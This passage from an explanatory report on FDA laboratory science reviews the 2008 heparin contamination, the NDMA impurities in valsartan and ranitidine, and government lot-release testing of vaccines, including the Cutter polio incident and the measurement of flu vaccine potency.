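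As reports continued to arrive, Baxter wanted to recall almost all of its heparin. The FDA and Baxter postponed the recall in early February because the other large supplier, APP Pharmaceuticals, could not yet meet the whole country's needs. Nobody could yet tell a contaminated vial from a clean one, and the FDA advised doctors who had only Baxter's product to give the lowest dose they could, as slowly as they could.

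By the end of February, FDA chemists had rough methods for detecting contaminated heparin. Baxter expanded its recall on February 29, once the FDA was satisfied that there would be no shortage. The agency identified the type of contaminant on March 5 and published test methods the next day. Manufacturers could start screening their heparin 11 days before the agency named the contaminant as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS) on March 17.

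### Telling the two substances apart

One of the methods was capillary electrophoresis, in which an electric field pulls molecules through a very thin tube of liquid. Molecules with more charge for their size move faster. OSCS has four sulfate groups on each pair of sugars, while the most common pair in heparin has three, so OSCS reaches the detector first and appears as an extra peak. According to Pharma Manufacturing's *Sleuths on the Case*, a CDER group under Moheb Nasr used this method, along with enzymes that break down heparin, to show that the suspect samples contained something other than heparin.

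The other method, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), gives more information about structure. A chemist puts the sample in a strong magnetic field and records the radio frequencies at which its hydrogen atoms respond. Neighboring atoms shift these frequencies slightly, so the same chemical group produces signals at different positions in different molecules. Chemists give the position in parts per million (ppm). The acetyl group's signal, for example, is near 2.05 ppm in heparin, 2.08 ppm in a common natural impurity called dermatan sulfate, and 2.15 ppm in OSCS.

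NMR can detect OSCS at concentrations as low as 0.25 percent by weight, far below the levels in the contaminated lots. Researchers in Brazil measured about 5 percent in heparin from their own hospital, according to *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs*. *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections* reports "up to 30%" of suspect lots, which could mean the share of lots affected or the share of OSCS within them. Even the Brazilian level was 20 times the detection limit, so a manufacturer that routinely used NMR would have had little trouble detecting the contaminant.

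### Identifying OSCS and linking it to the reactions

*Oversulfated Chondroitin Sulfate is a major contaminant in Heparin* (Guerrini, Beccati and colleagues, 2008) describes how researchers identified the substance, starting with ten samples from the FDA, six suspect and four clean. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) concealed which were which before sending them for analysis. The NMR signals revealed galactosamine, a sugar that chondroitin contains and heparin does not. Three groups then tried different ways of concentrating the contaminant: breaking down the heparin around it, precipitating it with alcohol, and separating molecules by charge. More detailed NMR showed the four sulfate groups on each pair of sugars. Finally, the researchers made OSCS from ordinary chondroitin sulfate and found that it matched the contaminant.

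A second study, led by Takashi Kei Kishimoto of Momenta Pharmaceuticals, a Massachusetts drug company, tested whether the contaminant could have made patients ill. It appeared online on the same day in April as the first. All 13 lots associated with reactions in patients contained OSCS, according to HealthDay's *Heparin Contaminant Activates Contact System*. In human plasma, these lots set off a chain of reactions that releases bradykinin, which widens blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. OSCS made by the researchers did the same, so the effect did not depend on another impurity. Both the lots and the researchers' OSCS also lowered blood pressure in pigs.

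In the plasma experiments, a larger dose of contaminated heparin did not always produce a larger effect. The Hospitalist reported that heparin concentrations of 5 and 50 micrograms per milliliter produced C5a, a protein involved in allergic-type reactions, but that 500 micrograms per milliliter did not produce significant amounts.

Evidence from patients also implicated OSCS. In *Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin*, Blossom, Kallen and colleagues compared 21 dialysis facilities that had reported reactions with 23 that had not, and found that reactions were associated with Baxter's heparin. Of the 54 patients whose heparin lot was known, 52 had received contaminated heparin, according to a Saudi FDA summary (2008).

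OSCS alone doesn't explain who became ill. Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014), in *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, thought millions of American patients had probably received contaminated heparin, but the FDA received only hundreds of reports. There were no reactions at the Brazilian hospital. When its researchers tested their OSCS, it did not set off the reactions that release bradykinin, perhaps because it had lost some sulfate groups in transport or storage.

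### Who solved it

CDER's chemists deserve much of the credit for the early sorting, which let the outside team compare suspect samples with clean ones from the beginning. The sorting also helped the FDA decide which lots to remove first without leaving patients short of heparin. HHS told GAO that the rough tests were essential for this, although they probably flagged some clean lots.

The FDA had already begun working with outside scientists in early February. One was a special consultant to the agency, and two were at a university under contract. The agency chose the university partly for its advanced instruments and its closeness to CDER's St. Louis laboratory. FDA officials told GAO that the agency lacked the equipment and expertise to identify the contaminant and develop specific tests for it, which fits its advisers' 2007 warning that its science was weak.

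The structural work depended mainly on outsiders at MIT, the Ronzoni Institute in Milan, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Momenta. Some of their knowledge was very specialized. Ten years earlier, for example, Robert Linhardt of Rensselaer had helped study the blood-thinning activity of chondroitin with added sulfates. The FDA could hardly employ someone with a comparable background for every drug a supplier might adulterate.

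Company laboratories contributed too. Momenta assigned about 30 people to the problem for periods of a few weeks to three months. McKee, Bairstow and colleagues did a separate analysis of Baxter's heparin, published as *Structure Elucidation and Biological Activity of the Oversulfated Chondroitin Sulfate Contaminant*. Companies also tested samples they had kept and found OSCS in crude heparin from as early as May 2006. Contaminated material had therefore been in the supply for about 20 months before the FDA heard of the reactions.

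Two of the outside scientists worked for the FDA without pay while serving as paid consultants to companies linked to the contaminated heparin. BioCentury's *GAO reviews FDA actions during heparin crisis* noted that one of them had also co-founded Momenta, which was waiting for the FDA to decide on its generic version of enoxaparin, a drug made from heparin. FDA officials knew about these ties but did not consult the agency's ethics staff. They told GAO that there had been too little time and that CDER's staff could judge the scientists' advice for themselves.

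The FDA approved Momenta's drug in July 2010 and said that the collaboration had not affected its decision. Other researchers confirmed that the contaminant was OSCS, so there is little reason to doubt the science. But the FDA would have found it hard to reassure Momenta's rivals if they had suspected favoritism. If the FDA had had more heparin expertise of its own, it would not have needed so much help from a company whose application it was judging. In October 2010 the FDA issued rules for accepting free help in emergencies, including checks for conflicts of interest.

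### What a laboratory could not fix

The FDA inspected no heparin plants in China in the 20 months before the crisis, so it did not visit SPL's Changzhou plant while OSCS was entering the supply. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, investigators later found OSCS in the crude material that consolidators had delivered to the plant. A visit might not have been enough, because inspectors would have had to trace that material back through the consolidators to the workshops.

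When FDA inspectors visited consolidators, two of the companies refused them full access. One would not let the inspectors walk through its laboratory or see its records. The FDA still classified both inspections as needing no action. Chinese officials declined the FDA's request for a criminal investigation and denied that the contamination had happened in China. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* later concluded that someone had added the contaminants on purpose in the early steps of production, but the FDA never found out who was responsible.

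The outdated official test was also a failure of regulation more than of science. Chemists had published NMR spectra of heparin mixed with similar substances by 1989, yet the standard still allowed manufacturers to rely on a clotting test. USP added better tests within about three months once patients had been harmed, so technical difficulty probably did not cause the delay. The FDA had employed drug chemists throughout those years, but that was not enough to get the standard changed. Its staff either did not notice that the test was the wrong one or did not act in time, although defenders of in-house research say it helps staff notice such problems.

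### How many people died

Nobody knows how many deaths the contamination caused. NEJM Clinician reports 81 deaths linked to Baxter's multidose vials by April 2008. *Identification of Chemically Sulfated/desulfated Glycosaminoglycans in Contaminated Heparins* (Pan, Qian and colleagues, 2010) puts the number at 149 or more. *Heparin Mimetics* counts 246 recorded deaths among patients receiving heparin during the period, but describes their link to contamination only as possible.

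The FDA received reports of 132 deaths among heparin patients that occurred in the first three months of 2008, compared with 29 in the same months of 2007. These totals include duplicates, and publicity may have prompted people to report deaths they would otherwise have attributed to the patient's illness. However, doctors are not required to report such deaths, so the FDA may have missed others.

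When the FDA examined 94 of the death reports individually, it judged only three of the deaths to be probably or likely due to heparin, and it could not tell whether the heparin in those three cases was contaminated. Only 13 of the 94 reports gave a lot number, and many of the patients had already been very ill. The reports contained so little information that the count of three is a poor measure of how many people the contamination killed.

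### The new heparin standard

USP revised its heparin standard in three stages. On June 18, 2008, it added NMR and capillary electrophoresis, so manufacturers had to confirm a sample's identity as well as its ability to slow clotting. USP's experts worried that factory technicians would misread a full NMR spectrum, so they designed a simpler check. The technician checks that the five groups of signals heparin should produce are present and that certain other regions of the spectrum are empty. A signal in one of those regions suggests an impurity, even one that nobody has identified before.

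In October 2009, USP replaced the clotting test. Heparin works by helping a blood protein called antithrombin block two clotting factors, Xa and IIa. The new test measures both effects with purified ingredients, so OSCS cannot interfere as it could in the old one. The ratio between the two effects must be between 0.9 and 1.1. USP also replaced capillary electrophoresis with a form of chromatography that separates molecules by charge, because it was more convenient for factory laboratories. The new method can detect OSCS at 0.1 percent.

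The third stage, in 2014, set limits on the size of the heparin chains and tightened existing limits on impurities. Twenty-one laboratories in eight countries had measured 122 samples to establish what sizes were normal. FDA chemists continued to study heparin throughout the revisions, and Szajek and colleagues, who included FDA staff, credited this research with providing much of the scientific basis for the new standard.

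They also credited the new standard with ending the surge in adverse reactions, but the FDA had found by April 2008 that reports were back to their usual level, two months before the first revision took effect. The recalls and the test methods published in March are a better explanation. The FDA had also used those methods to test 141 import samples by June 2010. Three contained OSCS, including one from a Chinese shipment of crude heparin that arrived in December 2008, months after the FDA had declared the crisis over.

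## Nitrosamines in valsartan and ranitidine

In 2018, ten years after the heparin contamination, companies began recalling valsartan, a common drug for high blood pressure and heart failure. Some tablets contained N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen that had formed as an unintended by-product of manufacturing. A year later a private laboratory reported NDMA in ranitidine, the heartburn medicine best known as Zantac. The FDA learned of both problems from outsiders, and its chemists then had to find out how much NDMA patients were swallowing.

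### How NDMA got into valsartan

NDMA is one of the nitrosamines, which form when an amine (a type of nitrogen compound) reacts with nitrous acid. Nitrite salts in acidic conditions supply the nitrous acid, according to the FDA's *CDER Nitrosamine Impurity Acceptable Intake Limits*. With dimethylamine, the reaction is:

(CH₃)₂NH + HNO₂ → (CH₃)₂N–NO + H₂O

People also take in NDMA from drinking water and some processed foods. High doses cause tumors in several organs in animals, according to The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026).

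The Hospitalist reported that the contaminated ingredient came from Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical in China and that a change in the company's manufacturing process probably caused the contamination. Valsartan contains a ring of four nitrogen atoms and one carbon atom, which chemists build with sodium azide. Huahai had begun running this step in a solvent called dimethylformamide, and it used sodium nitrite and acid to destroy the leftover azide, which is toxic and can explode. But dimethylformamide can break down and release dimethylamine, which can react with nitrite in acid to form NDMA.

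Chemists design purity tests around the impurities they expect from a process, and nobody expected NDMA. Manufacturers also generally report impurities in routine tests only from about 0.05 percent, and the amounts of NDMA were much smaller. The most contaminated tablet the FDA later tested contained about 20 micrograms of NDMA and 320 milligrams of valsartan, or 0.006 percent.

Scott Gottlieb and Janet Woodcock, who then led the FDA and CDER, said that "neither regulators nor industry fully understood" how the process could produce nitrosamines, RAPS reported. The reaction itself was well known, but people had missed that the solvent could supply the amine.

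Huahai had some warning, because its chromatograms, the charts on which each substance in a sample appears as a peak, had shown unexplained "ghost peaks." The FDA later confronted the company over how it had handled them, according to Pink Sheet's *Probable Carcinogen Found Haunting More Firms' Valsartan API*.

### Measuring the contamination

Prinston Pharmaceutical, Huahai's American affiliate, was the first to tell the FDA about the NDMA, according to Drugwatch (2018), a website for people considering lawsuits over drugs. It is unclear from this account whether Prinston, Huahai or a customer detected it, but the warning seems to have come from industry rather than an FDA laboratory.

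The FDA announced the recall on July 13, 2018, and asked CDER's Office of Testing and Research to develop a test for NDMA. The resulting method, *GC/MS Headspace Method for Detection of NDMA in Valsartan Drug Substance*, combines gas chromatography with mass spectrometry. A chemist heats some of the drug in a sealed vial so that any NDMA evaporates into the space above the sample. Gas then carries the vapor through a long, thin column, where different substances travel at different speeds. At the end of the column, a mass spectrometer identifies each substance by the mass of its charged fragments.

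Chemists soon found a second nitrosamine, N-nitrosodiethylamine (NDEA), in some valsartan. *Combined N-Nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA) and N-Nitrosodiethylamine (NDEA) Impurity Assay by GC/MS-Headspace* describes the method the agency's laboratory developed to measure both. In December the laboratory added a version in which the chemist injects the dissolved sample directly. The FDA published all three methods, so any manufacturer could use them.

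The agency also tested recalled tablets from six companies. The FDA's *Laboratory analysis of valsartan products* gives the average amount in a tablet from the lots it tested:

| Company | NDMA per tablet (micrograms) | NDEA per tablet (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|
| Prinston | 13.18 to 20.19 | Not detected |
| Teva | Not detected to 16.55 | Not detected to 0.77 |
| Torrent | 0.45 to 11.53 | Not detected to 1.31 |
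| Hetero | 0.33 to 0.44 | Not detected |
| Mylan | Not detected | 0.04 to 0.38 |
| Aurobindo | Not detected | 0 to 0.19 |
| *Daily limit* | *0.096* | *0.0265* |

The highest NDMA result was 210 times the daily limit. Mylan's tablets would have passed a test for NDMA alone, but every Mylan product the FDA tested contained NDEA above the limit. The results don't show how common contamination was in valsartan generally, because the FDA chose products that companies had already recalled.

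The FDA had needed a university's instruments to identify the contaminant during the heparin crisis, but this time its own chemists did the measuring. In a statement that August, the agency described its St. Louis laboratory as "the most advanced pharmaceutical laboratory of any regulatory agency in the world," according to Precision Vaccinations' *FDA Testing ARB Products to Determine If They Contain NDMA*. The task was also easier than the heparin work because the chemists knew which small molecule they were looking for.

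### One extra cancer in 8,000

The FDA's limit for NDMA is 96 nanograms, or 0.096 micrograms, a day. The agency sets such limits at the intake that would cause about one extra cancer in 100,000 people who were exposed every day of their lives, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. If the risk is proportional to the total amount a person takes in, and a lifetime is 70 years, then:

extra risk = (daily intake / daily limit) × (years of exposure / 70) × 1/100,000

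The manufacturer's records suggested that contaminated tablets could have been on sale for up to four years. For someone who took the worst tablet every day for that long, the extra risk is 210 × 4/70 × 1/100,000, or about 1 in 8,300. *FDA Adds Context to Valsartan Recalls* (Brennan, 2018) reported that in July 2018 the FDA estimated one extra cancer among 8,000 people taking the top dose. For NDEA, the formula gives a risk of about 1 in 17,700 for someone taking two of Torrent's 160-milligram tablets a day, and the FDA estimated 1 in 18,000. The formula comes close to both FDA estimates, though the agency may have calculated them differently.

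These are worst cases. Taking Hetero's most contaminated tablets for four years would have added a risk of only about 1 in 380,000. In August 2019, Woodcock wrote that the vast majority of patients had received much less NDMA than the original estimate assumed (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Clarifies Impurity Risks From ARB Recalls*).

The estimate also assumes that risk rises linearly with dose, which NCTR's giant mouse study had tried to test. Counting cancers among patients could hardly check the estimate, because about one American in three develops cancer. Roughly 2,700 of those 8,000 people would do so anyway, and one more case would be impossible to notice. The FDA therefore had to rely on chemical measurements to decide which tablets to recall. It also told patients to keep taking their medicine until they had a replacement, since untreated high blood pressure is also dangerous.

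### Valisure and the heated sample

On September 9, 2019, the private testing laboratory Valisure petitioned the FDA to recall ranitidine after finding very high levels of NDMA using gas chromatography on a heated sample. According to RAPS, the FDA replied on October 2 that the heat had created most of the NDMA.

The ranitidine molecule contains a dimethylamine group and a nitro group. The headspace test heats the sample to 130 °C or more, according to *N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA) in Ranitidine*, an account by Emery Pharma, another private laboratory. At that temperature ranitidine breaks down, and its fragments can combine to form NDMA. The test had worked well for valsartan because that drug has no dimethylamine group. The FDA itself had published this type of test for valsartan and related drugs.

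For ranitidine, the FDA's chemists used liquid chromatography instead. They dissolved each tablet and pumped the solution through a column without heating it to high temperatures. A high-resolution mass spectrometer then measured mass precisely enough to tell NDMA from substances of almost the same weight.

The two laboratories' results differed widely. In a Valisure experiment that imitated conditions in the stomach, a 150-milligram tablet yielded 300,000 nanograms of NDMA, more than 3,000 times the daily limit. The FDA found between 10 and 360 nanograms in the over-the-counter 150-milligram tablets that Sanofi sold. The FDA's highest result for any product was 860 nanograms, about nine times the limit, according to its *Laboratory Tests*. By the formula above, taking that amount daily for ten years would add a cancer risk of about 1 in 78,000.

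The FDA still found NDMA in every sample, and nine of the 14 ranitidine entries in its results included at least one lot above the limit. The agency compared the amounts to what people get from grilled or smoked meat, but called some of them unacceptable. It then asked manufacturers to test every lot before releasing it, according to RAPS's *FDA to Heartburn Drug Manufacturers*.

Valisure argued that its result revealed a real weakness in the drug. Its own test at body temperature had found no NDMA, but its chief executive, David Light, pointed out that tablets can get hot in transit or in a parked car. Storage tests largely supported Valisure, showing that NDMA built up in ranitidine over time, especially in warm conditions. Citeline's *US FDA Requests Ranitidine Removal But Also Encourages Research For Stable Formulations* credits outside laboratories with this finding, while The Medical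 Letter credits the FDA. Both could be right if the FDA repeated the outside laboratories' tests.

In April 2020 the FDA asked companies to withdraw all ranitidine immediately. Testing each lot at the factory was no longer enough, because a tablet that passed could exceed the NDMA limit by the time a patient took it. The drug's instability had caused Valisure's test to overstate how much NDMA was in the tablets, but it was also a good reason to take ranitidine off the market.

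### What happens in the stomach

The petition also claimed that ranitidine turns into NDMA inside the body. If so, better storage would not help. The claim rested mainly on a small 2016 study in which people excreted more NDMA in their urine after taking the drug.

FDA scientists tested this with a randomized crossover trial. Florian, Matta and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Oral Ranitidine on Urinary Excretion of N-Nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA)*, gave 18 healthy adults 300 milligrams of ranitidine and, at another time, a placebo. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which. The scientists compared each person's results on the drug and the placebo because people get different amounts of NDMA from food. They also tested the drug with and without cured meats, which contain nitrite.

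Over 24 hours, the median difference in urinary NDMA between ranitidine and placebo was zero on the diet without cured meats. On the diet with cured meats, participants excreted 1.1 nanograms less NDMA after ranitidine than after placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance, according to 2 Minute Medicine. Urine is an imperfect measure because the body breaks down most NDMA before excreting it, but the researchers found no significant increase in blood either. The trial had few participants, all healthy and aged 28 to 43, so it is weaker evidence about older patients with stomach disease.

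Chemists in St. Louis approached the question from the other direction. Gao, Karfunkle and colleagues (2021), in *In Vitro Analysis of N-Nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA) Formation From Ranitidine*, put 150-milligram tablets in artificial stomach fluid at body temperature for two hours and varied the nitrite. The last step in forming NDMA depends very strongly on nitrite:

rate ∝ [dimethylamine] × [nitrous acid]²

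Cutting the nitrous acid to a hundredth makes this step 10,000 times slower. Ranitidine must also react with nitrite first to release the dimethylamine, so low nitrite should have an even greater effect.

In 50 milliliters of fluid, the chemists found only the 20 or so nanograms of NDMA already in the tablet when nitrite was at 100 micromoles per liter, the top of the normal range, and again when it was at 50 times that level. At 100 times, the amount rose to about 15,000 nanograms. In an outside study, Braunstein and colleagues had reported large amounts of NDMA, but they used nitrite at 10 to 500 times the top of the normal range. They acknowledged that their conditions might exceed what usually occurs in a stomach, RAPS reported.

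The researchers retracted their 2016 study after the FDA had finished its trial. They had measured NDMA by gas chromatography in samples that still contained ranitidine, and the method had produced a false signal, apparently the same problem that had misled Valisure.

Studies of cancer in people who took ranitidine have had conflicting results. *The Association between Ranitidine Use and Gastrointestinal Cancers* found more digestive cancers among ranitidine users than among people who took similar medicines. An earlier study with a similar design found no increase, though it followed patients for a shorter time.

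### A correction and a missed problem

Ranitidine is a good example for supporters of in-house research. Doctors in the United States wrote more than 18 million prescriptions for it in 2018, and patients were hearing that each tablet could contain or produce thousands of times the safe amount of a carcinogen. In less than a month, the FDA explained what was wrong with the test behind those reports and recommended a better one. The agency could then base its decision on its own results.

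An outside laboratory might have corrected the error too. Emery Pharma, which sells such tests, says it had suspected that heat was causing the error and had begun exploring liquid chromatography before the FDA's announcement. But if nobody at the FDA had been able to run the experiment, the agency would have had to choose between two private laboratories or rely on companies that wanted to keep selling ranitidine. The FDA had some stake too, having approved the drug in 1983, but it had less to gain from a low result.

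Critics can reply that the FDA should not have needed a petition. It had known since mid-2018 that NDMA could get into medicines, and ranitidine's structure plainly includes a dimethylamine group. The 2016 study turned out to be wrong, but it was a published warning that the agency had three years to check. The FDA began its trial only in June 2020, after ranitidine had left the market.

With nitrosamines, the FDA's laboratories measured what other people had already found, though FDA scientists do sometimes take up a question first. In *Ranitidine*, an interview about the two studies, they pointed out that nobody had done the necessary studies of whether sunscreen ingredients enter the bloodstream until the FDA did.

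Valsartan also counts against the argument that research makes reviewers better at spotting what a company has missed. A reviewer reading a description of Huahai's new process could have seen the danger only by recognizing that the solvent might release dimethylamine. A chemist who had worked with that solvent might have thought of this, but, as with heparin, the FDA's own chemists apparently did not warn of the danger.

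### Limits and reformulated tablets in 2026

Checking for nitrosamines is now a routine part of drug review. The FDA's *Control of Nitrosamine Impurities in Human Drugs* (2024) distinguishes small nitrosamines such as NDMA, which can turn up in many medicines, from those that form from a particular drug's own molecule. Companies must assess their products for both kinds. The FDA has published 14 test methods they can use, but tells them to validate a method for their own product first. Such validation could have exposed the problem with heating ranitidine.

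The limits for NDMA and NDEA have not changed. Many of the newer nitrosamines have never been tested in an animal cancer study, so the FDA sorts them into five categories by chemical structure and sets limits from 26.5 to 1,500 nanograms a day. A company can argue for a higher limit if the nitrosamine in its drug does not cause mutations in bacteria. The standard version of the Ames test, which checks for these mutations, can miss some nitrosamines, including NDMA, so the FDA recommends a more sensitive version based partly on experiments at NCTR.

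Removing these impurities has taken longer than the FDA planned. It wanted companies to submit the necessary changes for drug-specific nitrosamines by August 1, 2025. In June 2025, it acknowledged that many could not meet that deadline and accepted progress reports instead. The FDA also temporarily allows higher levels when a recall could cause a shortage. For the antidepressant fluoxetine, the interim limit in early 2026 was 7,200 nanograms a day, 72 times the usual limit. The FDA is still adding to the list of limits, most recently on July 24, according to Emery Pharma (2026).

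In *FDA Nitrosamine Updates and Issues Observed*, FDA chemist Liang (2026) told generic-drug companies that the agency expects them to prevent nitrosamines from forming, not just test for them at the end. The agency also does not accept treatment lasting only part of a patient's life as a reason for a higher limit. The FDA's own valsartan estimate was based on only four years of exposure, but the agency made it to explain a past risk to patients, not to justify selling more contaminated tablets.

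Ranitidine returned in November 2025, when the FDA approved a version from VKT Pharma with a manufacturing process that makes the drug more stable. As of April 2026, this was the only ranitidine on the American market, and it required a prescription. Patients have to keep the tablets dry in the original bottle and throw away any that remain 90 days after opening it, according to the FDA (2025).

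## Government testing of vaccine lots

For most vaccines, the FDA checks each lot (a batch from a single production run) before the company can sell it, whereas its chemists tested heparin, valsartan and ranitidine only after patients had taken them. The vaccine system took much of its present form in response to polio cases in 1955 that a new polio vaccine had caused in children.

### The Cutter polio vaccine

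Manufacturers made the vaccine by growing poliovirus and killing it with formaldehyde. In April 1955 the government approved six companies to sell it, and within two weeks there were reports of polio in newly vaccinated children. Investigators traced most of the bad doses to Cutter Laboratories in California, which recalled its vaccine on April 27, according to DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation*.

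Cutter's lots had passed the mandatory safety tests, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*. In these tests, monkeys and cultured cells were exposed to vaccine samples to detect live virus. The main safeguard, however, was the formaldehyde treatment. During the first two or three days, when enough live virus remained to measure, the amount fell by the same factor in each equal period. Manufacturers assumed that this would continue and treated the virus for long enough to make the vaccine safe on that assumption.

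If formaldehyde cuts the live virus tenfold every 12 hours, a vaccine that starts with a million infectious particles per milliliter will have one per milliliter after three days and should have one per 1,000 liters after six. Nobody could confirm the six-day figure by testing, because that would use up far more vaccine than the company had made. In practice, clumps of cell debris partly protected the virus inside them, so some of it survived longer than manufacturers expected. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's book on the episode, lists the manufacturers' incomplete understanding of the formaldehyde treatment among the causes.

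The safety tests could easily miss what survived. If live particles are scattered at random, the chance that a sample contains none is:

chance of missing the virus = e^(−particles per liter × liters tested)

If a vaccine lot has one live virus particle per liter, a half-liter sample will contain none 61 percent of the time. A 100-liter lot would contain about 100 live particles, so about 100 of its 100,000 one-milliliter doses could infect someone. A laboratory would need to test three liters to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the live virus.

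Accounts agree that ten people died. DocsTeach puts the number paralyzed at around 164, while *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives 200 permanently disabled. Estimates of mild cases vary more widely, from 40,000 in another account titled *The Cutter Incident* to 70,000 in *Vaccine Hesitancy*. Mild polio looks like many other childhood fevers, so any count of it is rough.

Bernice Eddy, who tested vaccines for the government at NIH, found in 1954 that samples from Cutter paralyzed some of her monkeys. She told her superiors, but the government licensed the vaccine anyway. Her result is good evidence for independent testing, but it also shows that testing protects people only if managers act on the results.

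After a few weeks' pause, vaccination resumed under stricter rules. Over the following months, the government required manufacturers to filter the virus more thoroughly, test larger samples and show that they could inactivate several lots in a row. NIH also enlarged its small biologics laboratory and made it the Division of Biologics Standards, the forerunner of CBER.

### How a lot gets released

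Under the FDA's current regulations (21 CFR 610), a manufacturer must finish its own tests before releasing any lot of a licensed biologic. The FDA can also require samples and test results from any lot and stop the company from distributing that lot until the agency releases it.

Before a product is licensed, CBER and the company agree on a lot release protocol, a standard summary of the company's test results, and CBER plans which tests it will repeat, according to the FDA's *Lot Release*. For each lot, the company submits a completed protocol and usually some samples.

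A protocol might cover six to ten tests, such as sterility and preservative content, according to the FDA's *CBER's Lot Release System*, a staff presentation from 2010 or later. Each specialist checks the tests they know. They may find a copying error or that the company has started using a new test method. They can question the company before deciding.

CBER reviews every protocol but doesn't test every lot. How often it tests depends on the product's risk and on CBER's expertise and available resources. It can test more if a problem appears. Under the FDA's internal procedure *SOPP 8408.3* (2019), staff aim to release a lot within 30 business days of receiving everything they need. The laboratories often start on the samples before the protocol arrives. This saved time during the 2009 influenza pandemic because CBER could run its 14-day sterility test while the company was still running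 its own tests.

Whole blood and other blood components for transfusion don't need this clearance. In December 1995 the FDA also stopped requiring routine release of each lot for well-characterized monoclonal antibodies and proteins made with recombinant DNA, according to its *Providing Lot Release Protocol Submissions* (2019). These kinds of products moved to CDER in 2003.

The maker of any other product can ask to move to surveillance, in which it sends CBER occasional lots but doesn't wait for permission to sell. Under the FDA's *Guidance on Alternatives to Lot Release for Licensed Biological Products* (1993), the maker should submit a record of every lot it has made over a suitable period, including rejected lots, along with complaints, recalls and major process changes. A couple of hundred lots without problems might be enough. Makers had applied for only a handful of products by the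 time of the staff presentation, which surprised CBER.

If CBER's results differ from the company's, scientists from the two laboratories may work together to find out whether the cause is the vaccine, a test ingredient or the way someone read the result. A lot that fails before release stays off the market. If a surveillance sample fails, the lot may already be in use, so the company may have to recall it, and CBER can require lot release again. CBER did so for a couple of years with one manufacturer that could not control the moisture in its product.

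### How many lots pass

In fiscal year 2020, 72 manufacturers made 5,974 submissions under the main lot release rule, including lots for surveillance, licensing and export, according to the FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2021). The agency completed 4,930 actions in fiscal year 2005, according to a 2006 notice with the same title. In 2008 CBER processed 6,313 lots, of which 5,793 were routine releases of approved products.

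The FDA does not appear to publish how many lots it rejects. CBER compared failures with the total number of lots tested when it developed its 1993 surveillance policy, but it left the figures out of the notice.

Britain's control laboratory tested every batch of COVID-19 vaccine for the country and had certified more than 210 by early 2022, according to *Freedom of Information request on first batch of COVID-19 vaccine (FOI 22/022)* (2022). Two others failed a test because the amount of RNA, the active ingredient, was outside the permitted range. In both cases the manufacturer withdrew its request for release, so the laboratory never formally rejected a batch, according to *Freedom of Information request on a follow-up question to FOI 22/465* (2022). An American count of rejections could also miss failures if companies withdraw lots in the same way.

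### Measuring a flu vaccine

Testing a lot of influenza vaccine requires one of the reference standards that CBER prepares, and each new strain needs its own.

Most flu vaccines work by exposing the immune system to hemagglutinin, a protein on the surface of the virus. A standard American dose contains 15 micrograms of hemagglutinin from each of three strains. Laboratories have traditionally measured the amount with single radial immunodiffusion, a method from the 1970s. For each strain, it requires a reference antigen, which is a preparation of the virus with a known amount of hemagglutinin, and an antiserum, which is serum from sheep immunized with the same protein.

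A technician mixes the antiserum into a warm gel, pours it in a thin layer and cuts small round wells in it once it has set. The technician then treats the vaccine with detergent, which frees the hemagglutinin from the virus, and puts a measured amount in a well. As the protein spreads outward, antibodies in the gel bind to it and form a solid deposit, which stops growing when they have captured all the protein. The technician stains the gel to show the deposit as a ring around the well, then measures the ring's diameter.

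More hemagglutinin makes a larger ring. Over the working range, the square of the diameter rises in a straight line with concentration:

diameter² = a + b × concentration

The constant *a* is roughly the square of the well's diameter, since a sample with no hemagglutinin leaves no ring beyond the well. The constant *b* depends partly on how much antibody is in the gel, so the technician has to run the reference antigen on the same gel to find *b*.

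In an invented example, the wells are 4 millimeters wide and the technician tests four dilutions of the reference alongside a vaccine:

| Sample | Hemagglutinin (micrograms per milliliter) | Ring diameter (mm) | Diameter squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 | 5.29 | 28 |
| Reference | 20 | 6.32 | 40 |
| Reference | 30 | 7.21 | 52 |
| Reference | 40 | 8.00 | 64 |
| Vaccine | Unknown | 7.30 | 53.3 |

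Each extra 10 micrograms per milliliter adds 12 to the squared diameter, so *b* is 1.2 and *a* is 16. The vaccine's concentration is (53.3 − 16) / 1.2, or about 31.1 micrograms per milliliter. A dose is half a milliliter, so it contains about 15.5 micrograms and meets the standard. If the ring had measured 7.1 millimeters, the dose would have contained only 14.3 micrograms. Because a difference of a fifth of a millimeter can change the result, laboratories repeat the test and average the measurements.

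The accuracy of the result also depends on the reference. If the reference antigen contains 10 percent less hemagglutinin than its label states, this dose actually contains 14 micrograms. Every laboratory using that reference would make the same error, so their results would agree and nobody would notice the error. The laboratories that produce references therefore have to calibrate them carefully, usually by comparing measurements with one another.

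### Waiting for the reagents

CBER makes these reagents for American manufacturers, and government laboratories in Britain, Japan and Australia also make them. Experts advising the World Health Organization usually choose strains for the northern winter in late February, and the FDA chooses the strains for American vaccines soon afterward. If a strain is new, scientists have to purify its hemagglutinin, immunize sheep with it and wait for them to produce enough antibodies. They also need a batch of the virus, often from a manufacturer, to make the reference antigen. The work often takes two to three months, and companies want to start shipping vaccine in the summer.

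Manufacturers can grow the virus while they wait for the reagents, but they don't know exactly how much to put in a dose. A company could aim for 18 micrograms of hemagglutinin per strain instead of 15 to be safe, but the same supply would then fill about 17 percent fewer doses. Waiting avoids this waste but delays the vaccine. CBER's new way of making antiserum for H7N9 influenza was therefore useful outside the laboratory, because a poor antiserum can delay a vaccine that is otherwise ready.

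Making reagents is easier to justify than repeating a company's tests. If each manufacturer made its own reagents, 15 micrograms from one company might not equal 15 from another. A contractor could make them if it had the sheep, the virus and the expertise, but someone would still have to decide which measurement was right when laboratories disagreed.

### What the testing adds

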